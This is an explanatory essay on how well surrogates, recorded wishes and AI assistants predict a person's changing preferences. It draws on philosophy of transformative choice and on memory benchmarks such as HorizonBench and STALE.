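Medical researchers have studied relatives' predictions most closely, because doctors often have to ask a family what an unconscious or confused patient would want. The person who answers is called a *surrogate*. To measure surrogates' accuracy, researchers ask patients who can still speak what treatment they would want in imagined situations, such as a coma or a severe stroke, and separately ask their surrogates to predict the answers.

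*The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) pooled 16 such studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them for the role, or if the two had already discussed the patient's wishes.

On a yes-or-no question, 68% is well above the 50% expected from guessing. Smucker, Houts and colleagues (2000) used a harder standard, the modal preference, which is the most common answer in the group. It predicted elderly patients' choices about life-sustaining treatment as well as the patients' chosen surrogates did. In the comparisons by Ahn and colleagues, digital copies also had difficulty doing better than predictions based on the group.

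A patient's own earlier answer, if there is one, is another possible guide. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nguyen and colleagues, 2014) reviewed studies that had asked people about end-of-life treatment more than once. In 17 of the 24 studies with suitable figures, more than 70% of preferences stayed the same. Preferences were more stable among seriously ill patients than among older people without a serious illness, and wishes to refuse treatment were generally more stable than wishes to receive it.

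If a surrogate keeps up with every change in the patient's life, and so stays right 68% of the time, a recorded wish predicts better whenever the patient is more than 68% likely to still hold it. By that standard, an old answer to the same question will often be at least as good as a relative's prediction. The comparison is approximate because the two reviews covered different patients, questions and periods. Recorded wishes also help only patients who have answered the question, and a form signed years ago may not mention the treatment doctors are now considering.

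### The personalised patient preference predictor

Rid and Wendler (2014), in *Use of a Patient Preference Predictor to Help Make Medical Decisions for Incapacitated Patients*, proposed a statistical model for patients whose wishes are unknown. It would predict what a patient wants from the preferences of people with similar characteristics, such as age and sex. Critics objected that even an accurate model would treat the patient as a member of a group and ignore the patient's own values and reasons.

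Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) designed their version to meet that objection. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, they propose fine-tuning a language model on material from the patient, such as their writing and earlier treatment decisions. Annoni and colleagues describe this material as the patient's digital footprints. The model would predict which of the available treatments the patient would choose, given their present condition. Earp and colleagues argue that such a prediction would reflect the patient's own reasons more directly and might also be more accurate.

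The proposal partly answers the objection about group data. But someone's emails may contain a great deal about their work and friends and nothing about feeding tubes. The prediction would then be mostly a typical patient's answer written in that person's style, which a family could easily mistake for knowledge of what the person would want.

The accuracy claim needs a test against always predicting the most common answer, since surrogates do no better than that. The 2024 paper is an argument that such a system is feasible and desirable, and does not include a trial. Researchers could run one like the surrogate studies, by asking patients who can still speak and comparing their answers with those of the model, the relative and the majority. To find out how quickly the records go out of date, they would have to ask the same patients again a year or two later.

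Old records may also not reflect what the patient wants now. Relatives rely partly on old impressions too, and developers could give more weight to recent material, but a relative who visited last week knows things that may never have reached the records. Even a recent record can mislead if the patient wrote it while healthy. The dialysis figures suggest that people who say they could never live with an illness often underestimate how well they would adapt to it. For a patient who has spent three years on dialysis, one decision to continue treatment during that time is probably better evidence than a hundred emails written beforehand about not wanting to depend on a machine.

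## Choices that change what a person wants

Someone who has never needed dialysis may have no settled view of it for a copy to discover. Even for a smaller decision, such as choosing between the two nurseries near her home, the woman with the travel assistant may not form a preference until she visits them or has been a parent for months. A copy that chooses for her before then has to predict that preference.

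### Preferences that form during the choice

The psychologist Paul Slovic argues that people often form a preference while answering a question about it, so the way someone asks helps to determine the answer. The main evidence in Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) comes from pairs of bets. He and Sarah Lichtenstein offered this pair to gamblers in a Las Vegas casino, using chips worth 25 cents each:

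| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11 in 12 to win 12 chips | 1 in 12 to lose 24 chips | 9 chips |
| Long shot | 2 in 12 to win 79 chips | 10 in 12 to lose 5 chips | 9 chips |

The gamblers first chose which bet they would rather play. Later they named the lowest price they would accept for each one. They chose the safer bet and the long shot about equally often, but priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% priced the long shot higher.

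Slovic's explanation is that setting a price draws attention to the size of the prize, because a price is an amount of money, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning. In a later experiment, the rate of reversals fell from 41% with cash prizes to 24% with prizes such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to show that careless experiments caused the effect, but the reversals remained when they added better incentives and tighter controls.

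If the woman would choose one nursery but pay more for the other, there may be no further fact about which she really prefers. A copy can still predict what she will say to a particular question asked in a particular way:

P(y | r, f)

A copy can predict a person's answer from her records and the form of the question. This can work well because the reversals in her answers when the form changes follow a pattern. But an assistant that also writes the question helps to produce the answer it predicts. Anyone testing a copy on an unfamiliar decision should therefore ask about it in more than one form, because if the copy's answer changes with the form, the person's might too.

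Slovic expects people to construct preferences mainly when the options are important, complex or unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. Researchers eventually eliminated the reversals in experimental markets where people made the same kind of choice repeatedly, saw the results and were heavily penalized for inconsistency. People also choose coffee and regular flights repeatedly and see the results quickly, whereas most parents choose a first nursery once. A copy therefore tends to have the most records of choices where preferences are already stable, and the fewest of choices where people will work out what they want on the spot.

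Some of the preferences people form while choosing also disappear quickly. Simon and colleagues (2008) found that people's preferences shifted during a decision, then returned to their starting point within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. An enthusiastic message the woman sends just after choosing a nursery may be poor evidence of what she will value in the next one.

### Why nobody can foresee being a parent, according to Paul

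The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that for some choices, no amount of thought beforehand is enough. She calls an experience *transformative* if it teaches people something they could not have learned without it and also changes what they care about. Her main example is having a first child. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul (2015) argues that people who decide whether to have a child by imagining what parenthood would be like for them do not choose rationally, whichever way they decide.

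Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, reviews the debate and sets out the assumptions behind her argument. Applied to a first child, it runs as follows:

1. To choose rationally, a person estimates how good each possible outcome would be and how likely it is, then picks the option with the highest expected value.
2. For someone deciding in the usual way, much of the value of having a child depends on what living as a parent would be like for her.
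3. To judge that value, she has to imagine the life from the inside.
4. She cannot accurately imagine a kind of experience she has never had, and being a parent is such an experience.
5. She therefore cannot estimate the value of having a child. The part she cannot estimate might also outweigh everything she does know, such as the cost.
6. So she cannot rationally compare having a child with remaining childless.

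Motherhood would also change what she cares about, so even with a perfect preview of her life as a mother, she would still have to decide whether to judge it by her current values or the ones she would have then.

The argument applies only to people who decide based on what parenthood would be like. Paul and Healy (2013), in *What you Can't Expect when you're Expecting*, accept that someone who wants a child solely to pass on DNA can choose rationally.

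Several philosophers reject step 4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes Elizabeth Harman's example of someone who helped raise a much younger sibling and so already knows a lot about being a parent. Paul replies that parenthood may not be transformative for such a person. This reply preserves the argument but makes it apply to fewer people, because many have looked after small children before having their own. Villiger reports a 2022 meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli, which found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. But people's predictions about familiar things, such as an afternoon snack, are also biased, so this finding doesn't show that they predict transformative outcomes well.

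### Can other people's lives fill the gap?

The most common reply to Paul is that a person can learn the value of an experience from others without knowing what it is like. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, argue that people can estimate the value of experiences they cannot imagine. If everyone who looks inside a mystery box has a good experience but nobody can describe it, it still seems perfectly rational to look. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, likewise argues that a woman who can't imagine motherhood can choose rationally by relying on what others say about its value.

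Paul has several answers, with different implications for a copy. One is that testimony can't supply the missing understanding. In *Reply to Symposiasts*, Paul (2019) imagines telling a man born blind that green will be his favourite colour if he gains his sight. The man learns something true and useful, but he still doesn't know what seeing green is like. She thinks this matters because someone who gives up a career or a way of life needs to understand why the exchange is worth it.

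This fails as an objection to prediction, because a proxy can predict that the man will choose green curtains without any idea of what green looks like. Similarly, other parents' histories could show how wishes change after a birth, even if nobody could have imagined the change beforehand.

Paul and Healy also doubt that other people's reports apply to any particular person. They argue that until a woman has a child, she can't tell whether she is more like the people who love being parents or the people who are happier without children. Suppose 1,000 women with records just like hers all have children, and 800 are later glad they did. Suppose also that the women differ in how well they cope with months of broken sleep, and that no record shows this difference before the birth.

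| | Women | Later glad | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cope well | 750 | 675 | 90% |
| Cope badly | 250 | 125 | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |

A forecast of 80% for every woman is too low for three quarters of them and much too high for the rest, and only an early sign of how each woman copes would correct it. Still, 80% is the best available estimate from those records. A woman can't improve on it by trying harder to imagine her future, because she lacks that early sign too and her own forecast is also subject to projection bias.

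Training data collected before and after such a change are harder to get than testimony. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that researchers can rarely create transformative experiences in a laboratory, though psychedelic drugs are a notable exception. The Templeton Foundation describes a study in which expecting parents say, three months before the birth, what they think they will learn from being a parent, then report three months after it how accurate their expectations were. Many thousands of such paired reports would be a good basis for a model if they also recorded what people wanted at each date.

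Paul's strongest answer is that the experience also changes the person who judges it. She points out that people seem content after a frontal lobotomy, but their contentment isn't a reason to have one. She also imagines a friend who has become a vampire and is delighted about it. The friend is honest, and probably right about how anyone else would feel after the bite, but now wants what vampires want. Parents may be in a similar position. Paul and Healy note that parents can hardly imagine life without a child they already have, and Harman considers the objection that parents' testimony is unreliable because they are glad their children exist.

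When a choice changes what a person wants, anyone building a predictor has to decide what it should predict. Paul and Healy wrote in 2013 that parents with children at home scored lower on measures of happiness than people without children, even though many parents describe deep fulfilment. A model that accurately predicts happiness ratings could therefore support advice against having a child, while one that accurately predicts whether people are glad they had a child could support advice in favour.

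Even a single agreed measure might not help. Suppose a model correctly predicts that the woman would be glad of her decision if she had a child and equally glad if she did not. Each prediction describes the person she would become, and together they give her no reason to prefer either choice. A model trained on many lives would therefore largely overcome the objection that nobody can know what she will want, but it would leave open whether her future preferences should guide her decision now.

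### When the forecast is right and still does not decide

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates and plans to give the land to the peasants. He knows that his ideals may fade with age, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it, even if he asks her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

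In middle age, the man asks his wife to revoke the document. A copy made in his youth would refuse, and one made in middle age would agree. Each would match what he wanted when its records ended. An excellent forecasting model would have predicted in his youth that he would one day want to keep the land. He already suspected this, which is why he signed. If his wife had treated that forecast as his real preference, she would have defeated the purpose of the document.

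Parfit also considers a man who, when he was young, wanted above all to be a poet, and whose wish did not depend on his continuing to have it. He now has no wish to write poems, though he thinks no less of poetry. Few people would say he must start writing for the sake of his younger self, so the Russian's case doesn't show that earlier wishes should always win. Neither case has to involve a bad prediction. People's reactions seem to depend on whether they think the Russian has betrayed something while the other man has merely lost interest. A copy can report what someone wanted at each age, but that isn't enough to determine which change was a betrayal.

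The same disagreement arises in medicine, with higher stakes. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed cheerful and enjoyed her simple daily routine. He imagines that, while still competent, she had signed a directive refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed dementia, and that she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

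Dworkin thinks doctors should follow the directive. He separates *experiential interests*, which concern having pleasant experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones, from *critical interests*, which concern whether a person's life as a whole goes well by their own standards. Margo still has experiential interests, but she can no longer form or revise a view of her whole life. He thinks the last such view she formed still has authority, and that respecting her autonomy means respecting that view.

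The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disagrees. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), she argues that people who sign such directives often know little about life with dementia and may find it less distressing than they feared. By the time Margo could discover this, she would no longer be able to change the document. Dresser also doubts that everyone cares as much about the shape of a whole life as Dworkin supposes. She gives more weight to the patient as she is now, who appears to enjoy her life and has a treatable illness.

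Dresser's point about information resembles the finding that healthy people rate life on dialysis lower than patients do. That finding weakens a directive written by someone who was mistaken about the illness. It doesn't weaken the directive of someone who predicted a contented old age with dementia and refused it anyway. Better forecasts can't resolve that dispute, which is about which preferences should have authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the more radical possibility that dementia changes Margo so deeply that she becomes a different person. Following the directive would then be like binding her to a stranger's wishes.

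Margo's survival may depend on which records developers use to train a personalised predictor of treatment preferences. A predictor trained on 30 years of her letters would probably recommend withholding the antibiotics, while one trained on what she has said and done since becoming ill would probably recommend giving them. To test either predictor, researchers would first have to decide whether to count her earlier wishes or her current ones as the correct answer.

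### Pettigrew's weighted selves

Richard Pettigrew wrote a book on choices of this kind after a long period of trying to decide whether to adopt a child. In Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, a short account of the idea, he proposes treating a person as a group of selves with different values and making decisions for the whole group. A University of Bristol description of the project gives the method, which is to take a weighted average of what the options are worth to each self:

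U(option) = w₁ × u(past) + w₂ × u(present) + w₃ × u(future)

Each u is the option's value to one self, and the weights w add up to 1. Suppose the woman is pregnant and must decide now whether to stay full time after her leave or move to four days a week. Five years ago, she was working hard to qualify for her job. Her copy predicts what she will want when the child is one year old. Each self rates both options out of 10.

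| | Full time | Four days |
|---|---|---|
| Past self, while qualifying | 9 | 2 |
| Present self, pregnant | 7 | 5 |
| Future self, with a one-year-old | 3 | 8 |

If the past self gets a weight of 0.2, the present self 0.5 and the future self 0.3, full time wins:

Full time: 0.2 × 9 + 0.5 × 7 + 0.3 × 3 = 6.2

Four days: 0.2 × 2 + 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 8 = 5.3

If the weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, four days wins:

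Full time: 0.1 × 9 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.6 × 3 = 4.8

Four days: 0.1 × 2 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.6 × 8 = 6.5

With the past self's weight held at 0.1, the answer flips once the future self's weight passes about 0.36, even though the woman and the forecast are the same in both calculations.

The method also shows how much the quality of a forecast matters. Suppose the copy's forecast leaves some chance that the woman will keep the preferences she has today. With the weights that favour the future self, four days wins only if the predicted change is more than about 60% likely, so a better forecast could change the decision. With the weights that favour the present self, full time wins even if the change is certain, so a better forecast would make no difference.

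Somebody must therefore choose the weights, and much of Pettigrew's book is about how to do it. An assistant gives all the weight to the woman's present self if it follows only her current instructions, and all of it to her future self if it follows only predictions of what she will want. Neither approach is neutral, and she may not know that her assistant uses one of them.

Paul objects that this approach treats a person's future selves like other people, when the difficulty is choosing a future that will be one's own. She also questions whether anyone can compare ratings across different selves. A rating of 8 from a mother may not mean the same as an 8 from the same woman before the birth, and doubling all of one self's ratings affects the comparison in the same way as doubling that self's weight. Pettigrew offers a way to match the scales, but philosophers still dispute whether any such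 method works. An assistant would also have to infer the ratings from records in which the woman never gave any.

### Trying to want something new

People also work deliberately to change what they value, a process Agnes Callard calls aspiration. For example, someone who can barely tell one wine from another may take a wine course because she hopes to appreciate good wine. In Callard's account, as summarised by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she has a *proleptic reason*, a provisional reason directed at a value she grasps only dimly. She can therefore act rationally before she fully understands what she is trying to value. Callard thinks many parents go through this process too, because they often decide to have a child in the middle of a long period of thinking and learning about parenthood.

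A copy that learns from past enjoyment has trouble accounting for a person's wish to enjoy different things. Suppose the woman buys a season ticket to a concert hall because she wants to come to love classical music. She is bored at the first three concerts. Her assistant detects that she left early twice and offers to sell the remaining tickets. It is right about her current taste, but she bought the tickets to change that taste and expected to be bored for a while.

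To serve her well, the assistant would need a record of what she is trying to become as well as what she likes, and some way to tell when she has given up. People abandon many such projects, and a model trained on how other people used their season tickets might correctly predict that she will stop going by spring. She could reasonably want to know that, but the prediction would be a poor reason to sell her tickets in January, because selling them would make it come true.

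Gradual change at least leaves evidence that a copy can use. After ten concerts, the assistant may see her staying to the end and buying recordings. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit recommended approaching big decisions gradually where possible, for instance by living with someone before marrying them. This lets a person back out, and it also produces records of a life closer to the new one than anything in the old archive.

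### Talking to a simulated future self

*Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that gives people a kind of preview of a choice by letting them talk with simulated older versions of themselves. The 192 participants were Americans aged 18 to 28, each facing a decision such as whether to go to graduate school or start work. They described their two options and their hopes for their lives in 30 years, then uploaded a photo and a voice recording. The system aged the face, cloned the voice and used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, to write the memories of an older self who had taken one of the options. Participants talked with one or more of these older selves for roughly 7 to 10 minutes. A control group thought the decision over in their usual way.

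One group met a version of themselves who had chosen option A, another met one who had chosen option B, and a third met both. A fourth group met both and one more, who had followed a new option C from the system. For someone torn between becoming a doctor and an engineer, the system might suggest becoming a professor of bioengineering.

| Older selves met | What the researchers counted | With older selves | Control group |
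|---|---|---|---|
| A only | Switched to A | 18.4% | 8.1% |
| B only | Switched to B | 15.4% | 5.3% |
| A and B | Switched either way | 34.2% | 10.8% |
| A, B and C | Chose a new option | 20.0% | 2.7% |

The evidence that a single older self persuades people to choose its path is weak. Neither of the top two results was statistically significant by the usual standard, although the paper's abstract calls the effect significant. The percentages in the first row represent 7 of 38 people and 3 of 37, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about one time in six. The results for the last two groups are stronger, but the control group never received a suggestion for a third option, so a written suggestion might have made the new option just as popular without the aged face or cloned voice.

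The experiment also measured how torn people felt, how much in control they felt, and how connected they felt to their future selves. People felt more connected in every group, including the control group, and none of these measures improved significantly more with the older selves than without them. *Future You* (2025), a related experiment with 92 people, compared different ways of presenting a simulated future self and also measured psychological effects.

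None of this shows whether the older selves resembled the people the participants will become. Poonsiriwong and colleagues say the older selves are simulations, not prophecies. They designed each one to describe a realistic life that had gone well, so a participant could meet a contented doctor but not one who had left medicine after five years. The system also based these lives on what people in their twenties said they would want in their fifties, so an older self may repeat the participant's own projection bias.

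The researchers recorded what people intended at the end of the session but not what they did afterward. Participants who changed their minds also reported weaker intentions to follow through. Since the shifts that Simon and colleagues measured had faded within a week, even a second questionnaire a few days later would have been informative.

Researchers could use long-running surveys to test simulated older selves. They could build one for each person who answered in their twenties decades ago, using only those early records, and compare its answers with what the person says today.

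## How assistants keep their record of a person up to date

An assistant in daily use gets new records from its owner all the time, so it does not depend on ones from decades ago. Suppose the woman tells her assistant one spring that she prefers late flights because they are cheaper, and it stores a note. When she asks for a flight to Berlin in May, it retrieves the note, adds it to the prompt and books a 9 p.m. departure. The next year her child is born, and the note now records a stale preference. She talks to the assistant about the baby nearly every day but never mentions flights.

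To book the right flight now, the assistant has to store the news about the baby, retrieve it when she asks about travel, work out that it changes what she wants, and act on that. If any of these steps fails, she gets the same late flight, so she can't tell from the mistake alone which step went wrong.

### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do with a preference

ChatGPT's first memory feature, launched in April 2024, was a list of notes. The model added to the list only during a conversation, and only after a strong cue such as a request to remember something. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026), the notes tended to become incorrect or irrelevant over time. Thurrott quotes an OpenAI statement that they could also contradict one another. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has also used a background process that OpenAI calls dreaming, which reviews past conversations and revises what the system remembers.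 In June 2026, OpenAI released a new memory system built on this process. After a user's planned trip to Singapore is over, for example, the system updates its note to describe the trip as past.

Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* shows that, in OpenAI's own tests, ChatGPT's score for following preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3% between 2025 and 2026, and its score for long-term accuracy rose from 52.2% to 75.1%. The Singapore trip is easy to update, though, because it has an end date and the system only has to check whether that date has passed. The system can't update the woman's preference for late flights this way, because her calendar doesn't show when she stopped liking them.

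Anthropic's Claude files what it learns under separate topics during a conversation. If someone mentions that a deadline has moved to September, Claude takes this into account in the next conversation, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* (2026). An older version of its memory, still available to large organisations, rewrites a single summary every 24 hours.

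Quick storage doesn't help if the assistant never stores the event. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* states that Claude keeps health and other sensitive subjects out of its memory unless the owner changes a setting. This protects privacy, but it could also keep a pregnancy out of memory. On a paid plan, Claude can still search old conversations, but it would have to search for a pregnancy when the woman asks about flights.

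Google's Gemini relies more on searching a user's data when they ask a question. It can search their Gmail, photos and past chats, and Google says Gemini determines for each prompt whether this material would help. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) explains that the system has to be selective because one person's emails and photos often add up to many times the million or so tokens (words or pieces of words) that Gemini 3 could read at once.

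Venkatachary acknowledges several mistakes Gemini can make. It doesn't always know about a divorce or a death, so it may suggest an anniversary dinner with a partner the user has left. It may recommend the sequel to a book the user returned the day after getting it. It may also miss a correction and recommend a steakhouse a week after the user says they don't usually eat steak. Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* adds that hundreds of photos taken at a golf course could lead Gemini to assume the user loves golf.

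Users can correct all three assistants in conversation, but checking that a correction has worked is harder. The summary ChatGPT shows users leaves out some of what the system may draw on, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Deleting the conversation in which the woman mentioned late flights may not delete the note the system made from it, and choosing "Don't mention this again" leaves the original source in place.

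### Recommender models with tastes that change

Film and shopping sites had to deal with changing tastes long before chatbots did. One simple approach is to give each record less weight as it ages. With a half-life of six months, a year-old record counts a quarter as much as one from today, and a two-year-old record counts a sixteenth as much. This soon removes the woman's outdated liking for late flights, but it also removes current tastes that she seldom shows. Suppose she goes skiing every January and always picks a quiet village. By the time she plans the next trip, all her earlier ones together weigh about a third as much as a single record made that day (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 and so on), so one odd choice last week would outweigh them all.

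Yehuda Koren's *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* (2009) proposed keeping all the data and letting the terms that describe each user vary with time. In this model, a person's liking for some quality in a film, such as how funny it is, has three parts on date t:

p(t) = p₀ + α × d(t) + s(t)

Here p₀ is the lasting taste, d(t) measures how far the date is from the middle of the person's rating history, and α is how fast and in which direction the taste drifts. s(t) is a shift that applies only on that day, perhaps because the person is in a bad mood or someone else in the house is using the account. The model estimates p₀, α and s(t) from dated ratings, then combines p(t) with how strongly each film has the quality.

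Koren also tried giving old Netflix ratings less weight, but predictions were best when old ratings kept their full weight. Users' tastes changed, but they still liked much of what they had liked years earlier, and old ratings also helped to show which films appeal to the same people. This agrees with the General Social Survey results, where most changes in people's answers did not last.

The drawback is that α can change only after the person's behaviour has. A film site may collect hundreds of ratings from one user, but the woman might have to turn down several late flights before a model like this registered the change. She told her assistant about the baby long before that. A language model could in principle use that news to predict the change before any new choices reveal it.

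### Six months of conversations with simulated users

*HorizonBench* tests whether language models do this. Li and colleagues generated six months of conversations for each of 360 simulated users, about 4,300 turns per user. Each user has a list of linked preferences, so a change in diet, for example, can affect the choice of restaurant. A life event has a 15% chance of changing any preferences, a rate based on the human ratings described earlier. When it does, a language model invents an event and new values for two to five linked preferences. The simulated user then mentions the event in a short conversation without stating the new preferences, though some later conversations express them.

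One simulated user, who owns a restaurant in Philadelphia, goes through a break-up in September and likes replies with stories and imagery. After several events, including a fire at the restaurant and a national heritage award, she comes to prefer step-by-step plans. In December, the night before a radio debate about her neighbourhood, she asks for a "confidence jolt". The model being tested must pick the best of five replies. The correct one gives her three steps for the next day, while another describes a lone advocate walking through the city at dawn.

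That second reply fits her old preference. Li and colleagues included the old value as an option to distinguish two kinds of mistake. A model that picks it has probably found what the user once said but failed to update it, while a model that picks one of the other three wrong replies may have found nothing useful. If wrong answers were spread evenly over the four wrong options, 25% of them would be the old value.

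Li and colleagues tested 25 models on all 4,245 questions in the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at 52.8%, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. On average, the models chose the old value in 29.2% of their wrong answers. Average accuracy was 25.1% on preferences that had changed and 27.9% on those that had not, a gap of 2.7 points before rounding.

All 25 models did worse on changed preferences, so the gap is probably real, but it is small. The models got nearly three quarters of the questions wrong even when nothing had changed, so most of their errors on the full benchmark must come from something other than outdated preferences, such as failing to find the relevant remark or to apply it. The excess of old values also varied with which of three language models wrote the questions. On those written by OpenAI's o3, 38.2% of wrong answers chose the old value,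 but on the other two sets the figures were 25.7% and 24.6%, about what chance would produce.

A smaller test gives clearer evidence that models fail to update. For 200 questions about changed preferences, Li and colleagues kept only the conversations expressing the old preference, the one mentioning the event, and any later ones expressing the new preference. This cut the history to a few thousand tokens. In another version, they added one sentence in which the user states the change outright. They gave both versions to two newer models that were not among the 25.

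| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Full six-month history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The same, with the change stated in one sentence | 49.0% | 69.0% |
| The model's own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

Removing everything irrelevant did not help either model, so they were not simply missing the evidence in a long text. Adding a sentence that directly stated the new value raised accuracy by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4. A paraphrase that never named the new value worked nearly as well, and an unrelated sentence in the same place served as a control. With only the relevant conversations, the old value accounted for 76 of GPT-6 Astra's 146 wrong answers and 47 of Gemini 4's 84, far above the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly across the four wrong options. The other three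 wrong options described preferences that need not have come up in those conversations, which probably made the old value stand out more.

Yet even when the change was stated explicitly, GPT-6 Astra chose the wrong reply about half the time. It recognised which preference a reply expressed 82% of the time when it read the reply on its own, so it seems to have had trouble using the user's preference to choose the best reply.

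The bottom row of the table matters for products that rely on written memories. Li and colleagues had each model write up to 400 words of notes about the user, recording any preference that had changed and why, and then answer from those notes. Both models did worse than when they read the conversations directly. A model writes its notes before it receives the user's later questions, so it may leave out details needed to answer them. ChatGPT and Claude have more elaborate memory systems, so the drop may be smaller for them.

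### Why a search misses the evidence

Most assistants can't reread everything a user has written, so they search for the parts that look relevant. Li and colleagues tested four ways of replacing the full history with ten turns, using the 2,484 questions about changed preferences. One method chose turns that shared words with the question, two used numerical representations of meaning, and the fourth took the ten most recent turns. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% with the full history and between 40.3% and 42.8% with the selections. Every other model they tried also did worse with selections. GPT-4.1 scored 19.9% with Mem0, a system that builds up memories as conversations arrive, and 19.3% with the full history.

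The searches fail because a remark about an event rarely resembles a question about a preference. When the woman asks for a Thursday flight to Berlin, a search easily finds her old message about late flights but tends to miss her message about the baby finally sleeping until six, which doesn't mention travel. In *HorizonBench*, the word search found the conversation about the event for 18.5% of questions, while picking turns at random would have found it for 22.1%. A better search engine would not necessarily help, because connecting the baby to the flight takes common sense, and neither text states the connection.

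### What the filter and the simulated users do to the scores

The low scores on *HorizonBench* are partly a result of how Li and colleagues chose the questions. They gave 45,006 candidate questions to five language models without the conversation history, and kept only the 9.4% that all five got wrong. This stops a model from scoring well by common sense alone, without using the history. But it also removes most cases in which the user wants what anyone would expect, such as when someone asks for comfort after a break-up and wants comfort.

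An assistant with real users would meet many such cases and easily get them right. The filter also explains how a model can do worse than guessing, because the reply that looks best in general is usually wrong on the questions that remain. When Li and colleagues kept questions that at least three of the five models got wrong, average accuracy rose by 11.9 points. The 52.8% is therefore useful for comparing models, but it doesn't estimate how often an assistant would misjudge its owner's preferences.

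Another problem is that the users are simulated. A language model decided how each event changed the user's preferences, so the "correct" answer is one that a model found plausible. Li and colleagues checked these answers by showing three people the old preference and the conversation about the event for 60 questions, and asking which of five values now fitted the user. The majority agreed with the benchmark on 86.7% of the questions, which is good agreement. The 25 models averaged only 29.9% on the 42 questions where all three people agreed with the benchmark, so ambiguous questions are not the main reason for the models' low scores.

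Real people's preferences also often stay the same after an event. The restaurant owner might win an award and still want a story the night before a debate. In the benchmark, 59% of the questions concern a preference that has changed, but in the human study behind it, only 17.5% of events counted as changing someone's preferences. A model that assumed a change after every event could do well on *HorizonBench* and badly with a real owner. Nobody has yet tested whether the models that score highest on the benchmark also better predict the later ratings of the 160 people in the human study.

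### The cyclist with a broken leg

In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested similar failures with facts as well as preferences. In their main example, a user says they enjoy cycling to work every day and asks for advice on gear. Months later, the user mentions breaking a leg playing basketball and asks how to recover. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but an assistant that then recommends a bike route has failed to infer that the user probably can't cycle for now.

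The benchmark has 400 invented scenarios of this kind, which experts checked, buried in up to 150,000 tokens of other conversation. In half of them, both messages concern the same fact, as when someone who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities in a new flat in Portland. In the rest, a change in one fact affects another, as with the leg and the commute. For each scenario, Chao and colleagues asked three questions:

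- A direct question about the old fact, such as whether the user still cycles to work.
- A question that takes the old fact for granted, such as a request for a bike maintenance plan because the user rides every day.
- An open request that mentions neither fact, such as a request for a commute plan for the week.

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the existing systems, at 55.2% overall. The table compares it with CUPMem, a prototype memory system that Chao and colleagues built.

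| Question | Change in the same fact: Gemini 3.1 Pro | Change in the same fact: CUPMem | Change in a related fact: Gemini 3.1 Pro | Change in a related fact: CUPMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 92% | 91% | 69% | 89% |
| Takes the old fact for granted | 30% | 78% | 14% | 75% |
| Open request | 71% | 32% | 55% | 43% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro usually identified the old fact as outdated when asked about it directly, but mostly answered as if the fact were still true when the question assumed it. This could easily affect the woman, because people often phrase requests in terms of old habits. If she asks for "my usual flight", the assistant has to detect that this flight no longer suits her.

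Chao and colleagues also examined LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems they tested. It found the new evidence for 77.5% of the first two kinds of question but answered most of them wrongly. The problem started when it stored the new information. In 60.5% of cases, the old memory was among the three entries it compared with the new one, but it marked only 3.3% of these old memories for updating. Both versions then stayed in memory, and for the direct questions a search ranked the old one first 88% of the time.

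CUPMem tries to update its memories before anyone asks a question. When a new conversation arrives, a language model picks out what has changed and looks for older memories that the change might affect, including ones on other subjects. It then decides whether to keep each one, replace it, mark it as out of date or mark it as uncertain. Answers can rely only on memories that passed this check. News of the broken leg would therefore lead the system to check the memory of the cycling commute at once, even though a search for "commute" would not have found the leg. CUPMem runs on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and raised its score from 8.7% to 68.0%.

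The system is weakest on open requests, where it did much worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro, perhaps partly because it runs on a small model. People mostly make open requests of their assistants, so the overall score of 68.0% probably overstates how useful the system would be in practice.

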